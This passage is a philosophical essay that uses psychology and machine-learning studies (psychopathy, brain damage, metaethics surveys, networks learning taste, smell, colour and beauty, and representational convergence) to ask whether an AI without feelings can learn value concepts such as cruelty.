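The psychopaths in Blair's study treated breaches of the rules as if they were as bad as hitting people, and tended to say that nothing was acceptable even with permission. This was unexpected, because one might have predicted that they would treat hitting people as a mere breach of the rules. One explanation is that they could not tell the two kinds of act apart, because other people's distress had never given them a reason, apart from the rules, not to hurt anyone. Another is that patients who hoped for release wanted to sound strict. Blair's design can't separate these explanations, and with ten people in each group, a few such patients could have had a large effect on the results.

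Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and told them in advance that half of the acts on the list were moral wrongs, so a prisoner who called every act a moral wrong would get only half right. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

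This is better evidence than Blair's that people with psychopathy can draw the distinction, but the change that removed the incentive also altered the question. A prisoner who knows there is an answer key can try to work out what the people who wrote it thought. The test may therefore measure whether he can predict other people's moral judgements, which he could do using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what others call wrong, and it can't show whether he judges the acts wrong himself.

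Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several to psychopathic patients at a Dutch forensic hospital, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups judged harm by physical contact worse than harm from a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched that of the others. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. If the patients' answers expressed what they really thought, they are examples of Brink's amoralist.

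A later meta-analysis of many such studies found only small correlations, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, between psychopathy and people's answers to dilemmas or their level of moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. However, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy were associated with opposite decisions in sacrificial dilemmas, so a total score could predict very little even if each component mattered.

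The results also depend on the task. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people might apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked members of the public separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect judgements about frightening people. A person who rarely feels fear might well underrate how bad it is to be threatened. If so, his concept of wrongness works for physical injuries but leads him to misjudge threats, and a test made up mostly of injuries and deaths would not detect the problem.

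One experiment comes close to separating a person's own judgement from their knowledge of other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which American online workers read the same dilemmas, but some said whether they themselves found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differ from the rest only because they misunderstand what society thinks, psychopathy should be related equally strongly to both kinds of answer. If they differ only in their own standards, it should be related only to the personal answers. The results suggested that both factors play a part, so at least some of these people were poorer at predicting others' moral opinions, even though they had heard those opinions all their lives.

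None of these studies examined people without moral feelings. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and many of the participants had never been imprisoned or diagnosed. Even severe psychopaths get angry and resent being treated unfairly, so they have some experience to draw on when they learn what "unfair" means.

### Damage to the brain's emotional system

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps to produce emotions such as guilt and compassion. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, and compared them with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve who had none. Everyone answered 50 hypothetical questions, including 21 about directly causing someone serious harm.

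Some of those 21 were easy, and on these the patients gave the same answers as everybody else. For example, they did not think it acceptable to kill someone for selfish reasons. In a typical hard case, people are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and somebody must decide whether to smother the baby. The patients were considerably more likely than either comparison group to approve of such acts.

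The earlier rule for cruelty contained a weight *w*, the amount of pain that a unit of benefit can excuse. The patients answered as if they had a larger *w* than other people, but agreed with them in every case where *w* made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect from the objection to the convergence argument, on which a learner without the usual feelings would get the clear cases right but draw the boundary somewhere else. There were only six patients, though, so the result is suggestive at best. It also does not show that their answers were mistaken, since many consequentialists with undamaged brains would also smother the baby.

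The study can't show whether someone needs emotions to *acquire* moral concepts, because the patients grew up with normal emotions and suffered the damage as adults. They are like people who go blind at forty and still know what red is. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were sixteen months old. Both behaved badly towards others and reasoned poorly about moral problems, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults usually still reason normally about them. That fits the idea that children need the feelings to learn the concepts. But the two also responded poorly to punishment, so they may have failed to learn from their upbringing for a more general reason, and two people are a very small sample.

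The damage doesn't remove all emotion, either. These patients are often irritable and quick to anger. A theory such as Prinz's, on which wrongness depends on the emotions involved in blame, could explain their normal answers to the easy questions by the emotions they still have. Refuting such a theory would require someone who had never felt any of those emotions but still classified acts as other people do. No one has found such a person, and a machine may be a better candidate.

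### Do people think there are moral facts?

Studies of blindness and brain damage test what people can do with a concept when they lack the sight or feeling that usually accompanies it. Psychologists have also asked people whether moral claims are more like statements of fact or expressions of taste.

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. One ethical statement was that it is morally bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday, and one statement of taste was that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students said whether each statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there can be a correct answer as to whether the statement is true.

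In both experiments, Goodwin and Darley then told the students that somebody else had disagreed with them about a few statements on which they had strong views. The students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that they might be mistaken themselves. The researchers combined each student's answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 for saying both that the statement was true or false (or had a correct answer) and that somebody had to be mistaken.

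| Kind of statement | Students called it true or false, not an opinion | Students said there can be a correct answer | Mean score, first experiment | Mean score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 90% | 89% | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 39% | 53% | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | about 55% | 64% | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | about 7% | 17% | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On the combined score, ethics was close to fact and far from taste, but the average for ethics hides large differences between statements. In the first experiment, 61% of students called the statement about the bank robbery true, while only 2% called the statement that abortion is permissible true, although on average they mildly agreed with it. In the second experiment, the figures were 83% and 22%. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 in the second, treated all eight ethical statements alike.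 The researchers also asked students about disagreement only for statements on which they had strong views, which probably raised the scores for ethics by leaving out many of the contested cases.

The figures for convention show a problem with using the method to test for response-dependence. In the first experiment, 86% of students called a statement about driving on the left true, more than for any of the ethical statements. Driving on the left is wrong in the United States only because of what Americans have agreed to do, yet there is a correct answer about whether it is wrong. Likewise, if "bitter" means bitter to most people, someone who says that black coffee isn't bitter is mistaken, even though the fact depends on human tongues. So a student who says that there is a correct answer about bank robbery may think that wrongness is like shape or that it is like bitterness, and we can't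 tell which from these questions.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, asked about dependence more directly. They explained to participants the difference between moral claims and claims about the nature of morality, checked that they had understood it, and excluded 55 of the original 172 people for careless or inadequate answers. That left 117, of whom 67 were online workers and 50 were students in South Carolina. In one task, participants chose the field that morality most resembles:

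- 10% chose science or mathematics, where people discover facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks.
- 11% chose religion, because God determines what is right.
- 46% chose social conventions, which each culture determines.
- 28% chose personal taste.
- 3% chose superstition and another 3% chose exclamations such as "Yeah!"

Across the general tasks of this kind, 77% of answers denied that there are objective moral truths. In tasks about particular moral sentences, the figure was nearly 90%. Of the ten sentences, the one saying that men who violently punish their children are cruel received the largest share of realist answers, at only 28%.

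Some of the striking contrast with the Princeton students probably comes from the method. In the task about which field morality resembles, four of the six options count as anti-realist, so people who answered at random would give anti-realist answers 67% of the time. In the tasks about disagreement, participants counted as realists of any kind only if they said that one side was right and the other wrong, and then said so again about people from different cultures. Anyone who wavered counted as an anti-realist. But Pölzler and Wright tried to exclude careless participants, and in a separate study with the same kind of task, people mostly gave realist answers about scientific statements, so the method doesn't always produce anti-realist answers.

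The same 117 participants also gave different answers depending on the task. When they chose among theories, only 7% picked the view that moral facts depend on what each individual thinks, but 47% gave the corresponding answer when the task was about two people who disagree. Support for the view that moral claims merely express feelings was 30% in the theory task and 3% in the disagreement task. Perhaps many participants had no settled theory of morality and worked one out from the options in front of them.

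Pölzler and Wright left response-dependence out of the options because they did not expect it to be popular with ordinary people, so anyone attracted to it had to choose something else. On the realist option, a wrong act would still be wrong even if you, or most people in your culture, thought otherwise. Lewis could accept that, since people might think otherwise only because they had failed to imagine the act vividly enough. So could someone who ties wrongness to the responses people actually have now. The relativist option, on which an act is wrong only if most people in the culture believe it to be, is close to a basic equation with a judgement as the response. People with response-dependent views could therefore have given answers on either side, so the 77% is not an estimate of how common those views are.

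Even the option about God is hard to classify. Pölzler and Wright count it as realist, although it makes wrongness depend on a mind, as Euthyphro's view made piety depend on the love of the gods. Goodwin and Darley found that people who based their ethics on a divine being were more inclined to treat moral claims as objective. Those people may have been thinking of a standard that no human could change, but such a standard could still be somebody's response.

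Later researchers have not agreed on what to call these positions. Moss and colleagues (2025) point out that studies have used "objectivism", "realism" and "absolutism" for the same view, and sometimes the same word for different views. Comparing percentages across studies is therefore risky, even where the headline results seem to conflict.

Opinions of this sort bear on what concepts people have. Wright's test is whether somebody with the concept could come to know the basic equation by reflection, so if most people rejected the equation after careful thought, that would count against it. It wouldn't be decisive, because people often follow rules they can't state. Hardly any English speaker can explain why "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't. How people apply "cruel" when somebody's feelings change is probably better evidence about the concept than their answers to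 a question about moral facts.

Some realists have used ordinary opinion to argue about value itself. They say that because morality seems objective to most people, we should presume it is objective until somebody shows otherwise. Pölzler and Wright suggest that their results may reverse this presumption. But a presumption in either direction is weak, since most people can be wrong, as they were when they thought whales were fish. Even if a perfect survey found that 90% of people think wrongness depends on majority opinion, being in the majority would not make them right unless majority opinion also decided what wrongness depends on.

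## Networks that learn colour, smell and taste concepts

We can find out what tastes bitter to people by putting a drop of something on their tongues and asking them, without knowing what they believe about the nature of bitterness. This makes taste, smell and colour a good test of the strong claim, because we can measure the response that the concept depends on and check whether a network that never has the response can still learn the concept.

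### What bitter things have in common

Quinine, caffeine, Epsom salts and large amounts of saccharin all taste bitter, but a chemist would have no reason to group them together. *Bitter taste receptors* (Behrens and Schaefer, 2025) lists 28 bitter compounds, each from a different chemical class. The main online database contains about 2,400 bitter compounds, and for the vast majority nobody has found a chemical feature that marks them as bitter. They aren't all dangerous either. The list includes strychnine, but also a compound from hops.

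What they share is an effect on the mouth. People have about 25 kinds of bitter receptor, which are proteins on the surface of certain taste cells. Each of these cells carries only some of the 25, but they all signal the same taste. So, as a first approximation:

*x* is bitter if and only if *x* activates receptor 1, or receptor 2, or ... or receptor 25.

This is a list joined by "or", like the one Vallentyne allows for wrongness, and some of its items are themselves long lists. Behrens (2026), in *Taste 2 receptors in GtoPdb v.2026.1*, distinguishes specialist receptors, which respond to very few compounds, from generalists. The broadest generalist, TAS2R14, responds to 385 of the compounds in the database. According to *The Complex Journey of the Calcium Regulation Downstream of TAS2R Activation*, some of these compounds have no evident structural relation to one another. One compound can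 also activate several receptors. Another review, also called *Bitter taste receptors*, describes a test of 58 compounds on all 25 receptors, in which quinine activated nine of the receptors.

The chemistry of a substance may reveal little about how it tastes. The sweeteners saccharin and cyclamate each have a bitter aftertaste at high concentrations, but a blend of the two is less bitter because each blocks receptors that the other activates. Someone who had studied the sweeteners but not the receptors would have no reason to expect this.

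Biologists can now test for bitterness without a taster. They grow cells that carry one human receptor and observe which compounds activate it. The concentrations required usually agree well with those people can taste. A learner could therefore find out what is bitter without asking anyone, but only through a test that uses a human receptor, and no comparable test exists for cruelty.

A network can learn to predict bitterness from molecular structure alone if people have labelled enough molecules. In *A chemical language model for molecular taste prediction*, Zimmermann, Sieben and colleagues (2025) took a network that had already learned from molecular structures written as text and trained it further on molecules with taste labels. They kept back 2,254 of their 15,025 entries for testing. The network was right about whether a test molecule was bitter 95.8% of the time, but a program that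 never answered "bitter" would have scored about 90%, because few of the molecules were bitter. Still, the published scores imply that the network correctly identified roughly 165 bitter molecules and made about 95 mistakes in total, which is far better than guessing.

The network did badly on molecules with more than one taste. It had seen all 257 of these molecules in training, but it gave exactly the right set of tastes for only 25 and usually gave just one taste. It had been trained to give a single label each time. A network trained to give each act a single moral label might similarly miss that a nurse's lie can be both kind and dishonest.

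### A map of smells

Smell is at least as hard to predict from chemistry. *Hierarchies of smell* gives examples in which adding a single methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) leaves a molecule's smell unchanged, and others in which it makes the molecule odourless.

The best-known attempt to learn the pattern is *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023). Lee and colleagues combined two catalogues from the fragrance trade, which gave them about 5,000 molecules with human descriptions such as "creamy" or "grassy", drawn from 138 labels. They then trained a graph neural network, which takes in a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, to predict these labels. Just before its output, the network represents each molecule as 256 numbers, which Lee and colleagues use as coordinates on a map of smells.

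To test the network, they obtained 400 molecules that were not in the training data and trained a panel of at least 15 people to rate smells on 55 words. They discarded 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too faint or the sample was, or might have been, impure. For each of the remaining 323, they compared the network's 55 predictions *m* with the panel's average ratings *p̄*, and did the same for the ratings *pⱼ* of each panellist *j*. The network did better than the typical panellist if

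corr(*m*, *p̄*) > median of corr(*pⱼ*, *p̄*) over the panellists.

This was true for 53% of the molecules. The figure was 41% for an older method trained on the same labels but with a standard chemical description of each molecule.

The panellists had an advantage in this comparison because they could smell the sample, while the network had only the molecule's structure. The network also had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues designed it to predict the average, while panellists reported what they smelled themselves. Someone with unusual smell receptors may differ from the average without having made a mistake.

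The grouping came from people's descriptions. When Lee and colleagues arranged the same molecules by a standard measure of chemical structure, the members of each family of smells, such as floral or meaty, were scattered. The trained network's map kept each family together, with jasmine and lavender inside the floral region. The researchers also assembled 41 sets of three molecules in which the two that smelled more alike were the two less alike in structure. The network got half of these sets right, compared with 19% for the older method.

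This fits Pettit's account of how responses pick out a property. The network needed human responses to learn which differences between molecules matter to smell, but not to predict the smell of a new molecule. How many examples it needed depended on the smell. Fishy smells mostly come from one chemical group, the amines, and the network learned "fishy" from few examples. Musks belong to at least five structural classes, and "musk" was the only label on which the network did worse than every panellist. Lee and colleagues say they would not expect the network to recognise a musk with a large ring of carbon atoms if the training data had contained none.

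Several networks have produced similar maps of smell. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* reports that another network's representation predicts positions on Lee and colleagues' map with a correlation of 0.85. This looks like the agreement that the convergence argument starts from. But researchers fitted these maps to people's descriptions of smells, so the agreement may show only that the descriptions have a consistent pattern that different methods can find.

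### What language models know about smell

Lee and colleagues' network had labels made for the purpose, but a language model has to rely on what people have written about smells, which is much less than they have written about how things look. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, gave 1,010 questions to 21 versions of language models. The best overall, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4%. The table shows the highest score any version reached on six of the benchmark's eight tasks.

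| Task | Best score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a molecule has a smell | 92.0% | 50% |
| Choose its main smell from four | 80.0% | 25% |
| Identify a food, drink or other source from the molecules it gives off | 80.0% | 25% |
| Say which of two molecules smells stronger | 74.9% | 50% |
| Say which of two molecules smells more pleasant | 74.9% | 50% |
| Judge how alike two mixtures smell, on a four-step scale | 35.0% | 25% |

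The models scored about seven points higher on average when the question gave a molecule's name instead of its structure. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on associations between words. A model trained on text that describes vanillin as smelling of vanilla doesn't have to infer the smell from the molecule's structure. The strongest models scored only slightly lower when given just the structure, but they may have identified the molecule from it and then reproduced what people say about its smell.

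Pleasantness is the closest thing to a value in this test. The best models' pleasantness ratings correlated with people's at about 0.60, slightly higher than for strength.

When two mixtures smelled alike, the models were right about 85% of the time if the mixtures shared many molecules, but almost never if they shared few. The models seem to have relied on shared molecules to judge whether mixtures smelled alike. This works for many mixtures, so a test using only those would have suggested that the models could identify which mixtures smell alike.

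### Colour from text alone

Text contains much more about colour. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied three early language models that had learned only from text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took 18 common English colour words and measured how similar each model's internal representations of every two words were. They compared the results with CIELAB, a map of colours on which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

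τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons.

BERT's best score was 0.26, when it processed the words in sentences. At that score, BERT and the map agreed on which of two pairs of colours was more alike in roughly 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple counts of which words occur near colour words reached 0.17.

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a readout, a simple function that turns a network's internal representation into a prediction, in this case a position on the colour map. They represented each of 330 colour samples by averaging the model's representations of the names that 51 people had given it. The readout for BERT accounted for much of the variation in the samples' positions, scoring up to 0.76 after subtracting its score with shuffled positions. But a readout fitted to word counts scored 0.72. The test samples had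 mostly the same 18 names as the samples used to fit the readout, in different proportions, so the readout could do well even if the model's representations contained little information about colour. The comparison of similarities is better evidence, and it shows a real but modest match.

Researchers can also ask a model directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli in six domains: pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and the timbre of musical instruments. Each prompt described the task and gave three examples with human ratings before presenting a new pair. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human data.

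The correlation between models and humans was 0.92 for pitch and was also high for loudness and colour. The highest correlations for consonants, taste and timbre were 0.57, 0.54 and 0.42. The consonant figure is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46 with each other. The pitch and consonant data were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

The way the researchers described the stimuli may have helped the models. For colours they used codes such as #FF0000, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Like a camera's three channels, these three colours suit human eyes, so a model can reproduce part of the human arrangement of colours by arithmetic on the codes alone.

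Marjieh and colleagues also tested where the models put the boundaries between colours, which matters more to the objection than similarity does. GPT-4 and groups of English and Russian speakers chose from 15 names for each of 330 colours. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers, while an earlier group of English speakers scored 0.73 on a similar task. GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people called only 15 of them turquoise. In Russian, it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do, but put the boundary in a somewhat different place, with 18 colours in the darker category where they put 29.

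Later results are more mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six small models, much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, on thousands of colour descriptions in several languages. They scored how closely each model's arrangement of the colours matched CIELAB, with a maximum score of 1. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models reached 0.20 to 0.26 in an early layer and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 in the last. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal". Within each model, the arrangements for different languages started out much more similar to one another than to CIELAB, at 0.56 to 0.71.

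Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages use colour words and not how colours look. This contrast may be too sharp, since people who speak different languages have much the same eyes, which is probably one reason they use colour words in similar ways. Colour information can also be present even when the overall match is weak. A readout from an early layer of one model could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

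Training on pictures doesn't guarantee a close match with humans either. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested which colours 162 models trained on images and text matched to each of 100 words. Many of the models' choices were further from the human consensus than the human baseline, and some newer families of models made worse errors than older ones. However, *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a comparison of 16 networks in which CLIP, one of the older models trained on captioned pictures, came closest to the fine detail of human similarity judgements.

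### How far this carries over to value

None of these networks could taste or smell, and several of those tested on colour had learned only from text. They still learned a good deal about bitter, floral and red, much as people blind from birth learn about colour from what others say. If response-dependence alone prevented a machine from learning a concept, they should have failed. Defenders of the strong claim therefore need some further reason why value is harder to learn. The results fit the weak claim, since the networks learned these concepts from records of human responses. A network given the structure of every molecule but no labels would have had no basis for grouping the different kinds of musk together, even if it was good at recognising objects such as dogs.

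Value may be easier than smell to learn from text, because people seldom describe smells in detail but often argue about blame and fairness. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared language models with human ratings of about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, and the models did better on features that have little to do with the senses or movement. If text records moral argument much better than it records smells, a language model's weakness on mixtures of odours may be little evidence of how well it grasps cruelty.

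But people disagree more about value, and in a different way. When Lee and colleagues' panel rated the same smells twice, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.80. Much of the difference between panellists is noise, which averaging reduces. Putnam and Nozick, however, would presumably each have given the same answers about welfare spending if asked again, and averaging their answers would produce a view neither held.

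People also agree less about which responses to discard in morality than in smell. Lee and colleagues analysed 50 of their samples and found that in 15 an impurity had caused the smell. One compound seemed buttery only because it contained traces of diacetyl, which is known to smell of butter. Another smelled of flowers and pine to the panel, and the network predicted both, but the pine came from an impurity, so the panel and the network were both wrong about the compound. Everybody accepts that a chemist who finds an impurity has a reason to throw out the rating. It is much harder to say what counts as an impurity in a moral judgement. Most people would discard a juror's judgement if it came from a dislike of mumbling, but they would disagree about whether to discard one that came from religious conviction or squeamishness, and that disagreement is partly moral.

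Choosing the judges raises the same problem. Lee and colleagues admitted people to the panel only if they rated smells consistently and chose reasonable labels for 20 common ones. Strictly speaking, this presupposes some of the answers, which Wright's test rules out. The presupposition is harmless for garlic, because nobody disputes what garlic smells like. An entrance test for moral judges would be equally uncontroversial only if it were so easy that almost everyone passed.

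Finally, a learner may have to judge cases unlike any in the record. Suppose a company sells a drug that makes caged hens content. In nearly everything people have written about caged hens, confinement and distress go together, so a network could match our past judgements by using either, just as the language models could rely on shared ingredients when they compared smells. With the drug, the hens are confined but not distressed. A panel could quickly tell us whether two mixtures smell alike, but people would probably disagree about whether it is cruel to keep these hens in cages, and some would want to think about it first.

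## Experiments on whether perceptual representations carry evaluative responses

People who disagree about the caged hens may agree completely about what the hens are like. Suppose a representation describes each flock with two numbers. The first is 1 if the hens are free and −1 if they are caged. The second is 1 if they are content and −1 if they are distressed. Two populations share this representation, but one judges a farm only by whether its hens are free, and the other only by whether they are content.

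| Flock | Shared representation | First population's evaluation | Second population's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and content | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Free and distressed | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Caged and content | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Caged and distressed | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The populations agree about which flocks resemble which, so any measure that compares their representations gives a perfect score. But their evaluations have a correlation of zero, as we can check by multiplying the two evaluations in each row and averaging the results:

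(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.

Other populations might care about both things. If an evaluation is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, the correlation between two evaluations is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This correlation can be anything from −1 to 1 while the similarity score stays perfect. The populations might not notice that they differ. Before anybody invented the drug, nearly all flocks belonged in the first or last row, where both give the same verdict.

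The shared representation still helps a learner, as human-like similarities helped Wynn and colleagues' agents. A learner that knows the evaluation is a weighted sum can work out the weights from ratings of the first two flocks and then predict the ratings of the other two, but its evaluations will match those of whoever supplied the ratings.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that a similarity score also leaves open what a representation is about. It uses a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dogs usually cause a certain state in somebody's brain, but in poor light a horse sometimes causes it too. The state represents dogs, not dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and its correlation with both can't explain why. Two brains could share the state and agree about which animals are alike, and that still wouldn't determine what the state represents.

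The same puzzle arises for value. A state in a language model that responds to descriptions of cruel acts might represent either cruelty or acts that people call cruel. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses a state for, which similarity scores don't measure.

### Neighbours and distances

Huh and colleagues measured convergence by counting shared neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they found the ten pictures nearest to each picture in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average proportion that match:

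score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*,

where *n* is the number of picture-caption pairs, *k* is 10, and *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours of pair *i*. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reached is well above that, but it means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched.

The choice of *k* can decide whether such a score detects a difference in values. Suppose that caring about freedom makes the difference between free and caged hens look twice as big to the first population, and caring about contentment makes the difference between content and distressed hens look twice as big to the second. The flock most like the free and content one is then the free and distressed one for the first population and the caged and content one for the second. The populations never agree on a flock's nearest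 neighbour (*k* = 1), but they always agree on its nearest two (*k* = 2), because the flock that differs in both freedom and contentment is the furthest away for both populations.

Real networks may differ in a similar way. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models agree about which attributes an object has but weight those attributes differently, depending on their training data and task. They broke representations down into small sets of active features and found that these often matched better across models than the original representations did. If they are right, strong models should mostly agree about near neighbours but may disagree about distances. The weights in their theory concern an attribute's importance for a model's task, not its moral importance. Still, the two populations in the example disagree about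 weights, and on this theory trained models can too.

The recent dispute about convergence is over how much of this agreement is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues found that two features of large networks raise the usual scores even when the networks have nothing in common. First, some measures rise when a network uses more numbers to represent each item. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

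Their correction is to shuffle the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they take a threshold *t* that chance would exceed about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

A raw score of 0.5 looks impressive, but if shuffled pairs often reach 0.4, the calibrated score is only about 0.17.

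They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Huh and colleagues had reported that better models agree more. This trend largely disappeared for measures that compare all the similarities at once. For one popular measure of this kind, the correlation between a language model's ranking and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

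A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that local versus global is the wrong contrast. Junwon You and colleagues point out that counting neighbours ignores distances, while the global measures depend on them, so they devised a global measure that ignores distances too. For each model, it joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then calculates the proportion of links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance on this measure as well, and more capable models generally agreed more.

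Then they required the lengths of the shared links to match. Under the mildest version of this requirement, a link whose length differs by 10% between the models counts for 0.91 of a full match, and the scores fell to 83–86% of their original size. Under a stricter version, the same link counts for 0.39, and the scores fell to 35–39%. Under an even stricter version, it counts for almost nothing, and the scores fell to less than 6%. The trend towards more agreement in better models also weakened.

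So networks agree about which things are alike much more than about how alike they are. This makes it harder to infer agreement on value from agreement on perception, even before we consider human responses. Two people can agree that drip-feeding shampoo to rabbits resembles testing a hay-fever drug on them more than it resembles surgery, and still disagree about whether the drug test is cruel.

### Predicting feelings from pictures

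The best evidence against the weak claim comes from networks that can't feel anything and were never trained to predict feelings. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 vision networks, most of which had learned to recognise objects or to find patterns in unlabelled pictures. They used a standard set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 822 people had rated each picture for arousal (how much it stirred them) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it was), and another 751 people had rated its beauty. A second set of just over 500 pictures, including faces and works of art, had ratings for beauty only.

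For each layer of each network, the researchers fitted a readout to the average human ratings of all the pictures but one, and used it to predict the rating of the picture they had left out. They then repeated this for every picture. To allow for noise in the ratings, they divided the squared correlation between predictions and ratings by the squared correlation between the averages of two halves of the raters, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. For beauty in the first set, this gives

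0.746² / 0.989² ≈ 0.57,

which means that the typical object-recognition network accounted for 57% of the variation that any predictor could have explained.

| Rating | Explainable variance, average of 72 object-recognition networks | People whose own ratings were further from the group average than the networks' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, first set | 51% | 78% |
| Valence, first set | 45% | 17% |
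| Beauty, first set | 57% | 74% |
| Beauty, second set | 61% | 100% |

The best network trained only on pictures explained 73% on average. A version of CLIP explained 87%, but its training captions probably included remarks such as "a beautiful sunset", so it may have learned partly from people's responses.

Conwell and colleagues also tested untrained copies of the 72 object-recognition networks. Every trained network predicted feelings better than its untrained copy, so a network's size alone does not explain how well the readout works. The 22 networks that had learned from the same sort of pictures without human labels predicted feelings as well as those that had learned to name objects. Among 24 networks of one design, each trained on a different visual task, the two that recognised objects and scenes did best.

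The better a network learns what is in pictures, the better its representation predicts how people feel about them, which is what a defender of the convergence argument would hope to find. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) reported similar evidence in an earlier paper, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*. Networks trained only on pictures accounted for the vast majority of the explainable variance in beauty ratings, and adding language to the training helped only a little.

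However, Conwell and colleagues trained the readout on human ratings. If they had reversed every rating, so that ugly pictures counted as beautiful, every network would have scored exactly the same. The scores are therefore not evidence that the networks respond more favorably to pictures people find beautiful.

The result still shows that people's feelings about pictures are related to something a vision network learns, since otherwise no readout could have predicted the ratings of new pictures. So beauty, at least in photographs, is not as shapeless as McDowell thought evaluative concepts might be. Visual patterns go with it, and a network learns many of them before anyone trains it on people's preferences.

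The weak claim therefore needs a qualification. A network's success with perceptual concepts is fair evidence that it could match human evaluations after a modest number of ratings, since the same training improved both. But it is hardly any evidence that the network will arrive at human evaluations without ratings. The convergence argument requires this second hypothesis, because its conclusion is supposed to follow from the structure of the world.

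People also disagreed considerably, which the averages don't show. When the researchers fitted separate readouts to individual people, the average correlation for beauty fell to 0.43. It ranged from 0.67 for the most predictable person to slightly below zero for the least, and people with unusual taste were harder to predict. A network might be worse at representing the features these people respond to, or their responses might depend on things that aren't in the pictures. Either way, a designer who relied on these representations would serve typical people best.

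### From beauty to cruelty

Conwell and colleagues collected no moral ratings, so we can only guess how well their method would work for cruelty. There are several reasons to expect it to do worse.

People rated the beauty of a picture, and the network received the same picture. A photograph of a man kicking a dog, however, leaves out facts that determine whether he was cruel. In the first set of pictures, the networks predicted feelings about scenes best and feelings about people worst, and morality is mostly about people. In the second set, they did worst on art, where people also agreed least. Like a judgment of cruelty, a painting's appeal presumably depends partly on what the viewer knows about it.

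Valence also differs from moral value. A photograph of a spinal tap is unpleasant to look at, but the doctor isn't being cruel. A photograph of a girl inviting everybody except one boy to her party might be charming, even though she is being cruel. Using a readout for unpleasantness to detect cruelty would therefore flag many medical procedures and miss most snubs.

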